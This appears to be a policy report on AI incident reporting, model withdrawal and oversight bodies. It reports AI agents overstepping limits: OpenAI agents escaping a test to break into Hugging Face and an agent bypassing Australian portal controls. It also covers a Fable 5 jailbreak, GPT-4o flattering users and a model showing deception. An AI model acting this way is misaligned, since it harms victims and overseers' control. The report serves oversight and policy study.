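OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in shows how warnings can fail to stop an incident. Agents had been leaving one another messages on a shared server since May. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the alert to a test in which the agents were using the server to move through the network, and let the test continue. The server failed on 4 July, and the next day staff found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, closed the holes they knew about and restarted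 the tests on 7 July. The agents were on the internet again a day later, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July.

Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company detected it, largely with its own AI. Gleason told the hearing that the safeguards on closed frontier models had stopped Hugging Face from using them to analyse the attack, so it had used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

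Law enforcement agencies therefore heard about the attack from the victim within days, but were not told who the attacker was. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July. Two days later, The National (2026) reported that it was unclear whether anyone had notified the White House or the federal agencies responsible for cyber security.

In this case, a rule for responding to alerts would probably have helped more than additional logging. The security tool raised an alert two weeks before the break-in, but the people who investigated it made the wrong decision. An overseer could require a company to stop a test whenever its agents get past a security control, and to tell a senior manager before restarting it. Outside testers later found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents, and OpenAI has since extended that monitoring.

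The Australian government waited much longer to learn of a breach. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into a portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) reports that OpenAI took three months to disclose it. The agent had opened non-public files, but investigators found no patient records among them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026). Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Another 'Rogue' Agent Incident* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the late notice unacceptable and that a task force was investigating.

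Duball reports that OpenAI had sent notices to 100 outside organisations by the end of September. The notices also covered agents that might have slowed down an online service or otherwise affected a website, so not all of these organisations were victims of break-ins. Anthropic had found its own cases only when it went back through its test logs after OpenAI's disclosure, which shows that the number of known incidents depends on how hard companies look.

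In September, Spain's data protection agency received its first report of a data breach by an AI agent. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes an agent that allegedly logged in, found a vulnerability and reached personal data. EU data protection law generally requires organisations to report a breach of personal data within 72 hours of learning about it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The duty falls on the organisation that held the data, so it applies even if the attacker used a private copy of an open-weight model. An AI overseer could learn about many such attacks by getting copies of these reports, provided the victims said whether they suspected AI.

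### What companies have to report

New laws on AI incidents mostly put the duty on developers. They differ in what counts as an incident and in what the recipient has to do about it:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act: most capable general-purpose models | EU AI Act: high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report? | Frontier developers | Large frontier developers | The model's provider | The system's provider; an organisation using the system must also pass on incidents it finds |
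| What counts? | "Critical safety incidents" | The same definition as in California | Serious incidents, such as a death, serious damage to health or property, or major disruption of infrastructure | The same kinds of harm, and breaches of fundamental rights law |
| How soon? | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days | Normally 15 days at most; 10 for a death and 2 for major disruption of infrastructure |
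| Who receives the report? | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The national market surveillance authority |
| What must the recipient do? | Review developers' reports and publish an annual summary | Publish an annual report | No fixed deadline for a response | Take appropriate measures within seven days |

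Only part of this is in operation, since New York's law and the EU's main duties for high-risk systems have yet to take effect.

Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold for a report, and that the state knew about the recent incidents because companies had disclosed them voluntarily. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain how an incident this serious could fall outside the law. Three of the law's four categories of critical safety incident require actual harm: at least an injury, and in one case more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that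 shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI's agents may have met parts of that definition, but outsiders could not easily tell whether they had deceived anyone or merely used every means available to finish a task. Arnold and Llerena object that a company has to answer this question before the law requires it to report, although reports are meant to help people answer it. Illinois uses the same definition as California and New York, so having three state laws adds little to what overseers can see.

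The Office of Emergency Services told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cyber incident at an AI company. That limit is reasonable for minor incidents such as phishing emails, but an overseer of frontier AI should hear about an agent that escapes from a test and breaks into another company. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it, according to Constantin.

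The EU's definition covers less extreme harm, such as a single death, but leaves out most near misses. Its rules for high-risk systems are stronger in other ways. A hospital that discovers a serious incident must tell both the provider and the authorities, and the authorities have a week to take measures. The Californian office has to review developers' reports, but the law does not require it to investigate them. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, allows the office to pass the reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. It also exempts them from public records requests.

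Reporting deadlines do little to uncover incidents that nobody has found. A deadline of 15 days from discovery gives a company no reason to search its old logs, and a company that searches thoroughly will have more to explain. Arnold and Llerena note that companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than those that stay quiet. Requiring all companies to search on a regular schedule, using a set method, would reduce this disadvantage for careful companies.

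There is still no official count of reports under SB 53. When the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, asked Snow whether any had arrived, he did not give a number. Mission Local quotes her as saying it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. The first annual report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Johnson (2025) points out that it will be anonymised, so the public will not learn which models were involved. If it lists no incidents, that will be very weak evidence of safety, because the best-known incident of the year did not qualify.

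Officials with legal powers can also demand information directly. METR and Redwood Research, the outside groups that studied the Hugging Face incident, had to accept OpenAI's terms. Mission Local reports that their study covered only 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had seen irregular activity in May, and that they agreed not to judge how well the company's safeguards and response had worked. California's Attorney General was not bound by those terms. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that he subpoenaed OpenAI around the start of October and sued it in November. But he could start only because the incident was already public.

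### More reports than anyone can read

Arnold and Llerena would make many more incidents reportable but keep most reports short and let officials ask for details later. Once the agency understood a type of incident, it could narrow the reporting rules for it. The workload seems manageable if the reports come from a few developers. If five companies each sent 400 reports a year and an official spent eight hours on each report, the work would take 16,000 hours a year, or about nine full-time staff.

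Reports from the public could be far more numerous. If one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users complained each month, the overseer would receive 12,000 complaints a month. Reading them at ten minutes each would occupy about 13 full-time staff, not including any investigation.

Software can do much of the sorting. Palo Alto Networks told the California hearing that its own security centre records about 90 billion events a day with only 12 to 14 staff, because AI reduces the events to a few cases that need a person. The company sells such software, and attacks on a network are easier to recognise than bad medical advice. Kellogg and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for hospitals. But staff who see too many false alarms would learn to dismiss alerts quickly, so an overseer should look at how companies handle alerts as well as how many they get.

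### Privacy and how long to keep logs

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring training runs does, and that the law on this is less developed than the technology. Removing names helps, but it may not protect someone who mentions having a rare disease and living in a small town. A government database of conversations would also attract hackers, and future officials might want to search it for political opponents.

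Leaving the conversations with the provider would be safer. The overseer could write a search, have the provider run it, and receive the number of matches and a few examples with identifying details removed. Officials would need a court order to see an identifiable person's conversations. The overseer would have to trust the provider to run the search properly, but could test this by opening ordinary accounts, staging some conversations that break the rules, and checking how many appear in the results.

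If OpenAI had deleted its agents' logs after 30 days, it might have had little left to examine by the time the Australian incident became public. But keeping everything for years would expose more data to theft and legal demands. A sensible compromise might be to keep records of agents' actions, such as the websites they visited and the commands they ran, for longer than private conversations.

Heavy monitoring also gives people a reason to leave hosted models. Some already have good reasons to do so. Gleason gave the example of electric utilities, which use open-weight models on data that regulations forbid them to send outside their own systems. But criminals would be among the first to switch if providers monitored more closely, and some of the activity that most worries officials would no longer be visible.

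### Estimating how much goes unseen

Nobody knows what share of AI harms overseers find out about. One way to estimate it is to take two sources that find incidents independently and count the incidents that appear in both. Biologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked fish in a second.

Suppose providers' logs include 200 serious medical errors in a year, a review of randomly chosen hospital records finds 50, and 10 are on both lists. The logs then include 10 of the 50 errors found by the review, or 20%. If they include the same share of all errors, the total is about 1,000. The two lists together contain 240, so about 760 went unseen. The true number would be higher if both methods tended to find the same obvious cases.

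To do this, an overseer would need hospitals to record which AI system they used for each decision, and would need permission to match those records with the provider's. The staged conversations would provide a separate check on how much the provider's monitoring misses.

For open-weight models, investigators could examine a random sample of serious cyberattacks in depth and record whether the attacker used AI and, if possible, which model. If most of the attacks involved hosted models, better monitoring by a few providers could prevent a lot of harm. If most involved private copies, or investigators usually could not tell, there would be a stronger case for spending additional money on the victims' defences.

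## What can be halted, withdrawn or repaired

An official who learns of a dangerous fault in an AI system usually has several options short of switching it off. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) draws on how computer security teams respond to incidents and describes five kinds of correction: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use a model, restricting what it can do, banning some uses, and shutting it down. The table below adapts this list and puts the mildest action first.

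| Action | Who can do it | How fast | Legal power | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block an account | The provider | Seconds, if software does it | Terms of use | Honest work on the same account |
| Limit a function | The provider | Minutes with an existing filter, weeks if it needs a new one | Terms of use, or an EU order | Harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones |
| Restore an earlier version | The provider, if it kept one | About a day | Terms of use, or an EU order | Products that need the newer version |
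| Withdraw a model | The provider and any cloud companies that host it | Hours | The provider's own decision, an EU order, or (disputed) US export law | Every product built on the model |
| Stop the hardware | The data centre's operator | Minutes, once someone has found the right machines | The customer's contract, or a court order | Everything else on those machines |

A provider can combine these actions. In one scenario that O'Brien and colleagues describe, criminals build long-running agents on a company's model, and the company responds by cutting the number of requests each customer can send per hour. It exempts emergency services and energy companies that it has approved in advance. Such exemptions don't work if attackers can break into the exempt accounts. In another scenario, the company withdraws its model from everyone because they can.

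Some failures do their damage before people can meet to decide on a response. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. O'Brien and colleagues propose letting software trigger some corrections automatically, with a low threshold for mild ones such as filtering and a high threshold for a shutdown. Wrongly blocking one answer is a nuisance, but wrongly shutting down a hospital's software could kill someone.

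The EU's AI Act explicitly allows the European Commission to demand that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine it for refusing. National authorities can order a company to withdraw an AI system that breaks the rules, and must set a deadline of no more than 15 working days. The United States has no comparable statute, so its government used export law when it wanted two models withdrawn in June 2026.

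### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an order letting developers volunteer their most advanced models for up to a month of government vetting before release, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

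Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, soon found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on Thursday, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, and he did the same day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies contacted the administration.

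At 1 p.m. on Friday, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company. At 5:21 p.m., the Commerce Department sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationalities, so it cut off everyone, and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

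Officials gave several reasons for the export controls. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a further worry that China could copy the model through distillation. Officials called the controls a last resort after hours of pleading with the company, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

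Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. The company had seen a demonstration of the jailbreak, which uncovered a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It argued that if every developer had to withdraw a model used by hundreds of millions of people over such a narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

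Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the one working attack. Anthropic had a stake in this result, but anyone with Amazon's report could check it, since many of those models are commercially available. Anthropic also showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it.

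### The terms of return

On 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Customers who reached it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services had to wait a little longer.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the main technical change as a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks what people ask the model to do. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also blocks more programming requests that are harmless. Within days, users were complaining about restrictions on coding and basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

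The company also promised the government earlier access to important new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and computing power for testing. It began drafting a scale for how serious a jailbreak is with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A jailbreak would score higher if it gave attackers abilities they could not get elsewhere, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to use and was easy to find. Such a scale would have been useful on 12 June, when the company and the government were arguing over these points.

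### Speed, precision and due process

Anthropic withdrew the model less than five hours after the letter and little more than a day after Jassy's call. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, and Anthropic complied while disagreeing. The withdrawal shows that a government can get a very popular hosted model offline quickly, which people have often doubted. Restoring the model took another 18 days.

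The order was fast but imprecise. It named foreign nationals yet also cut off Americans, and if Anthropic's tests are right, attackers could still do the same things with other models. The eventual remedy was mild, a better filter with an older model as a fallback. Nobody could have trained that filter in 90 minutes, but Anthropic could probably have sent every request about software security to Opus 4.8 in the meantime. That would have annoyed programmers and left most other users unaffected. It is unclear whether officials would have accepted this.

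The legal basis was also a poor fit. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China but applied to foreigners from every country. Export law restricts the "release" of technology, and someone who sends Fable 5 a question never receives its weights or code. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal framework plausible on its face but notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. This suggests that many lawmakers did not think existing law covered it.

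R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* criticises the lack of published criteria. Without them, Anthropic could not know in advance which jailbreaks would lead to an order, or what would be enough to lift one. Under the 72-hour limit that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes for emergency orders, officials would have had to bring their evidence to a court by Monday 15 June. The court might have let the suspension continue, but a judge would have asked why it had to cover Canadians.

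An unpredictable process can also make companies less willing to share bad news. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, warn that a developer may hesitate to tell the government if it finds dangerous biological abilities in its next model. If it stays quiet, officials lose time they could have used to prepare.

### Two decisions by OpenAI

Companies reverse their own mistakes far more often than governments order them to. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on 28 April. The rollback reached all free users overnight, and the company expected to complete it for paying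 users the next day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

The rollback took a day, which was quick given that ChatGPT had about 500 million users at the time. OpenAI could move that fast because it still had an earlier version that people had used without this problem. Most of the delay came in the three days before the rollback, while the company was noticing the fault and deciding what to do. An overseer who wanted to shorten such an episode would gain more from faster detection and decisions than from faster engineering.

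In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The *Wall Street Journal* reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. No customer had built anything on the model, so shelving it did not disrupt any existing products. About seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. The GPT-4o reversal came too late to change the millions of conversations that had already taken place.

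A company can keep using a model internally after shelving its release. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has since deactivated it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August, while testing the earlier GPT-6 Astra, the company also paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. An order to halt a model should therefore state whether the developer's own staff and agents may keep using it.

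OpenAI made both decisions voluntarily, and neither shows what a company would do about a fault that customers like. O'Brien and colleagues worry that a careful firm that withdraws its model will lose customers to less careful rivals. They suggest developers could pool part of the losses, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their restrictions are largely unenforceable for open-weight models. Even a limited release can become permanent. In early 2023, Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights to a public file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies kept circulating.

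Officials can still ask websites to stop distributing a dangerous model, though this mostly stops casual users. They can also ask cloud companies to stop running it. A cloud company that can inspect its customers' files can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short code calculated from the file. But altering one parameter changes the hash, so the company would have to identify altered copies by their behaviour.

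Shutting down hardware could help when a criminal carries out an attack using a private copy of a model on rented chips. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a direct line between law enforcement and cloud companies. But police would first have to trace the attack to a particular data centre, and if it came from a home computer, they would need a warrant instead.

Officials can also help protect the targets of misuse, or prosecute the people responsible if they can find them. Fixing a flaw in hospital software stops every copy of a model from exploiting it, but no equally quick fix exists for a model that helps someone make a pathogen. For biological dangers especially, the most important decision is therefore whether to publish the model at all.

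Developers sometimes delay releasing open weights. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed an open-weight model a week before its planned release to run more safety tests, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo*. A week's delay might be excessive for a hosted model if the developer can fix it the day after release, but for open weights that week may be the last chance to fix anything.

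### A recall can reach every user and still fail

Cars are a useful comparison because their makers now repair some faults by software update. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, had concluded after a two-year investigation that Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla added warnings and checks through an update sent to the cars over the internet.

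In an ordinary recall, owners have to take their cars to a garage, and typically between a quarter and a third never do. An internet update usually reaches nearly all the cars, often 99% or more. In a recall of two million cars, an update would leave about 20,000 unrepaired, instead of at least 500,000.

But in April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate. The agency knew of 20 crashes involving cars that already had the update. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse that part. If an ordinary repair always works and reaches 70% of cars, it prevents 70% of the crashes. An update that reaches 99% of cars but prevents only half of their crashes prevents about 50%.

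A provider of a hosted model can reach all its users even more easily than Tesla can, so completion rates are little evidence of whether its fix works. Restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o was a fairly safe remedy because people knew how that version behaved. A new classifier is more like Tesla's update, because attackers may find a way around it and users may find it so irritating that they switch to a product with weaker safeguards. An overseer should therefore measure how often the harm occurs after a fix. Government researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before its return, and Anthropic says the researchers found them extraordinarily strong.

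### Depending on a system that disappears

Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers, had put Fable 5 at the centre of its product development within days of the model's release. Some of its programmers were Canadians working from Canada. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion sued the US government on 23 June, calling the harm from losing the model "immediate, irreparable and existential". Legion may have overstated the harm to support its case, and Anthropic's older models had stayed available throughout. Still, it is striking that a company could depend so heavily on a model that had been public for three days.

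Dependence on an AI system grows the longer it is in use. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days in 2022, when very few businesses relied on either. O'Brien and colleagues fear that companies will be more hesitant to withdraw a model once thousands of other products depend on it, and officials will probably be more hesitant too.

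A continuity plan should make that decision easier. To write one, a customer first has to find out where it uses the model. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that a sales tool or coding program may call a model indirectly, through a cloud service or under another name. The customer then has to choose a substitute for each use. The research firm Gartner advised companies to base this choice on the risk of the work and not simply accept Anthropic's automatic switch to an older model. A weaker model may be fine for drafting emails, but a hospital would need to test it before using it to calculate doses.

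O'Brien and colleagues recommend that contracts for critical uses specify a fallback, which might be an older model, ordinary software or a person. A hospital that returns to manual calculation needs enough nurses who still know how to do it, and they will need more time for each patient. Contracts should also let a provider withdraw a dangerous model without breaking its promise to keep the service running. Otherwise the provider will have a financial reason to restore the model too soon.

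A fallback that works for one customer may fail when everyone needs it at once. If ChatGPT went offline, its rivals might not have enough spare chips to handle even a modest share of its more than 2.5 billion daily messages. An overseer could ask customers that provide critical services which substitutes they have chosen, and warn them if most have picked the same one.

*Total Recall*, from the research firm Forrester, recommends that companies test fallbacks before they need them and explore models they can run on their own computers. The second suggestion is sensible for each company but makes overseers' work harder, because once a business responds to a sudden withdrawal by moving to a private copy, later withdrawals cannot reach it.

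### Repairing harm that has already happened

Halting a system does nothing for the people it has already harmed. If GPT-4o encouraged someone to leave a job in April 2025, restoring the earlier version did not get their job back. To repair the harm from the coding assistant that writes a security hole into its customers' programs, the provider would have to work out which versions had the fault and when, find the customers who used them, tell them how to recognise the hole, and help them close it.

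Halting, withdrawing and repairing all depend on records. Drug makers print a batch number on every package so that pharmacists can find a bad batch, but AI-written code usually carries no such mark. Anthropic keeps customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks. If a provider kept all its records for only 30 days and discovered a fault after six months, it could trace only about the last sixth of the affected work. Keeping a longer-lasting record of which customer used which version on which day would avoid this.

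The provider should also pay for some of the repair. O'Brien and colleagues discuss refunds and service credits for customers who lose access, but find no clear practice for people further along the chain. A small shop whose website has the hole may never have bought anything from the provider. An overseer could order the provider to fund a free tool that scans for the hole, which would help people whom neither of them could identify.

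### Drills that would show whether halting works

A written plan does not show that anyone can carry it out. O'Brien and colleagues recommend training staff for the most likely and the most harmful incidents. In one of their scenarios, a model starts taking over other users' requests at 1 a.m., when the chief executive and the head of security are both asleep. The night team's leader, who has the authority to shut the model down, does so. An overseer could test a developer's readiness by calling at 3 a.m. with a staged emergency and timing the response.

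The simplest technical drill would restore an earlier version of the model for 1% of users without warning the engineers on duty. The overseer would measure how long the newer version kept answering those users after the order. It would also send requests through every cloud service and partner product that offers the model, because one that was overlooked could keep a withdrawn model in use.

Agents need a harder test because turning off the model may leave behind a program the agent wrote, a password it copied or a payment it scheduled. A developer could let an agent start several such tasks inside a closed network, order a halt, and check a week later that nothing was still running. OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet a day after the company restarted its tests in July 2026, so a drill should also test the repair, preferably by having outsiders try to get around it.

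Hospitals and power companies should also practise working without their AI systems. A hospital could run one ward without its dosing software for a day, with extra staff on hand, and count the delays and errors. If the ward couldn't cope, the overseer would know before an emergency that withdrawing the software might do more harm than leaving it on.

Officials also need practice making decisions. A government could give them a realistic report of a jailbreak and an hour to choose an action from the table, then have a judge review the evidence within three days. If two teams given the same report chose very different actions, the criteria would need more work.

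Ten successful drills in a row would still be consistent with a halt that fails up to about a quarter of the time. To show with 95% confidence that halting fails less than 1% of the time, a developer would need about 300 successes in a row. This is realistic for steps that software can rehearse every day, such as blocking accounts or restoring an earlier version for a small group of users. OpenAI can't rehearse withdrawing ChatGPT from a billion people that often, so confidence in that step has to come mostly from testing its parts.

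## Staff, money and powers of AI overseers beside other high-risk sectors

To halt a dangerous model, a government needs people who can recognize the danger and someone with the authority to act on their findings. Currently, the best testers mostly work for bodies that have no power to issue orders.

### Bodies that can only test

The main American testing body is the Commerce Department's CAISSI, until recently called CAISI. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the centre's working budget at about $15 million because it also has a government technology loan. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 technical employees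 if the centre spent nothing on computing.

Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would authorise $20 million a year for the centre through 2032, though Congress would still have to approve the money separately. The bill would also cap the number of "critical technical experts" the centre can hire. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said the sum was too small. He offered amendments to raise it to $100 million and remove the cap, then withdrew both, saying nobody yet knew the right numbers.

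IFP estimates, task by task, that the centre would need $26 million a year for basic tests and standards, and $84 million for all its tasks under the administration's AI plan. The administration requested $27 million for 2027, but it prepared that request before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview.

IFP may even underestimate the cost of test engineers, because it assumes that many tests can run for years without major changes, freeing the engineers who built them for other work. AISI spent five months on its Zero Energy cyber range, and GPT-6.2 Astra beat it in every run. If other tests become too easy that quickly, the centre will have to keep its test builders permanently.

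NIST's official description of the centre's work, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified tests for national security risks, and help with voluntary standards. It mentions no power to demand a model or block its release. It also lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The centre has stopped publishing some of its safety reports but still issues guidance. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on the centre's draft advice about measuring uplift, meaning how much an AI system improves what a person can do.

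The power to stop a model belongs to the commerce secretary, whose department also houses the centre. Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June, and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes his export controls as effectively a licensing regime. Congress could require written findings from the centre before the secretary signs such a letter, or within a day or two afterwards in an emergency.

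Britain's AI Security Institute is much better funded. It reports a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. But as a research organisation, it depends on developers' cooperation. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the government plans some changes to legislation and a new approach to incident response.

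The American centre gets about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News. IFP says the United States would need to spend $850 million a year to match Britain as a share of total government spending. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because a large country does not need to test a model ten times as thoroughly as a small one. The $84 million estimate is a more sensible target.

Overseers have to spend some of their money on keeping their tests safe. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a ministerial statement to Parliament, includes AISI among the organisations whose AI agents last summer did things their operators had not intended. AISI recorded 19 such events in ten test runs, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). An overseer that runs powerful agents needs its own security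 staff, for much the same reasons as a developer does.

A budget also does little good if the jobs go unfilled. By February 2026, the Pentagon office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to a government audit described in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, reports 378 uses of AI across the department that month, or 126 for each filled post, although the military services do most of the detailed work themselves. The department had told its staff in January to adopt AI faster.

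Pay is probably the biggest obstacle to hiring. FedScoop reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wants experts to join the government for limited "tours of duty". This could fill posts fairly quickly, but an office staffed that way would keep losing people just as they had learned how the developers worked.

### Bodies that can compel

The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, according to the European Commission. Only some of them work on enforcement, because the office also funds research and promotes the use of AI in Europe. Since August 2026, the office has been able to demand documents from makers of general-purpose models, test the models and order changes. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

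California's AI reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes. There seems to be no public figure for how many of its staff work on AI. Only the state's Attorney General can sue a developer, for up to $1 million per violation. New York's Department of Financial Services, which will also be able to make rules, already charges banks and insurers for the cost of supervising them, so it has experience with funding oversight through fees.

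China's main AI regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has the strongest power over ordinary releases. A company must pass a security assessment and register before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The regulator has registered several hundred services and can order a company to suspend one. Provincial offices do much of this work, and public sources do not make clear how many people are involved. The assessments deal largely with forbidden content, especially political material, so a model could pass easily even if it were very good at hacking into power companies' systems.

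Most other governments have much less control over the companies that build frontier models. Schwab and colleagues studied 20 jurisdictions with no frontier developer, including the EU, Brazil, Kenya and Canada. They counted 144 bodies with some role in governing general-purpose AI, including nine dedicated AI regulators. About four in five of the 144 received their mandates before general-purpose AI became an issue. A data protection authority or telecoms regulator may do this work well, but its legal powers usually cover the businesses that use a model, not the company that trained it.

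Only 22% of the provisions the study found were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the study legally required developers to have their models evaluated, and almost every evaluation body lacked the power to act on its findings. The study's count doesn't measure how well any of these bodies works, and one good law could protect a country better than ten vague ones. But it suggests that testing is normally separate from the power to act on the results, and not only in the United States.

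### The figures for other sectors

The table compares these arrangements with five older systems of oversight. The figures are rounded, and most of those for the older systems date from 2023 or 2024.

| Sector and overseer | Entities | Staff | Staff per entity | Main funding | Permission needed first? | On-site presence | Power to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power: US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 54 plants | 2,800 | 50 | Fees from licence holders | Yes, for each reactor | Permanent, normally at least two inspectors per plant | Yes |
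| Large banks: US Federal Reserve | 8 banking groups | 120–160 (2014) | 15–20 | Fees from large banks | Yes, a bank needs a charter | Varies between agencies | Yes, together with other bank agencies |
| Civil aviation: safety branch of the US Federal Aviation Administration | 7,000 airlines, charter operators and repair stations | 7,500 | 1 | Aviation taxes and general taxation | Yes, for aircraft designs and operators | At some large firms | Yes, it can ground aircraft |
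| Medicines: drugs centre of the US Food and Drug Administration | 4,800 factories | 6,000 | Just over 1 | Mostly fees from companies | Yes, for new medicines | Periodic visits | Partly: it can withdraw approval but cannot order most recalls |
| Nuclear safeguards: International Atomic Energy Agency | 1,300 facilities and other sites | 850 | 0.7 | Contributions from governments | No | Visits, cameras and seals | No |
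| Frontier AI: AISI | 5–12 developers | Over 100 | 8–20 | General taxation | No | By agreement | No |
| Frontier AI: EU AI Office | 5–12 developers | Over 125 (2025) | 10–25 | EU budget | No | It can demand access to models | Yes |

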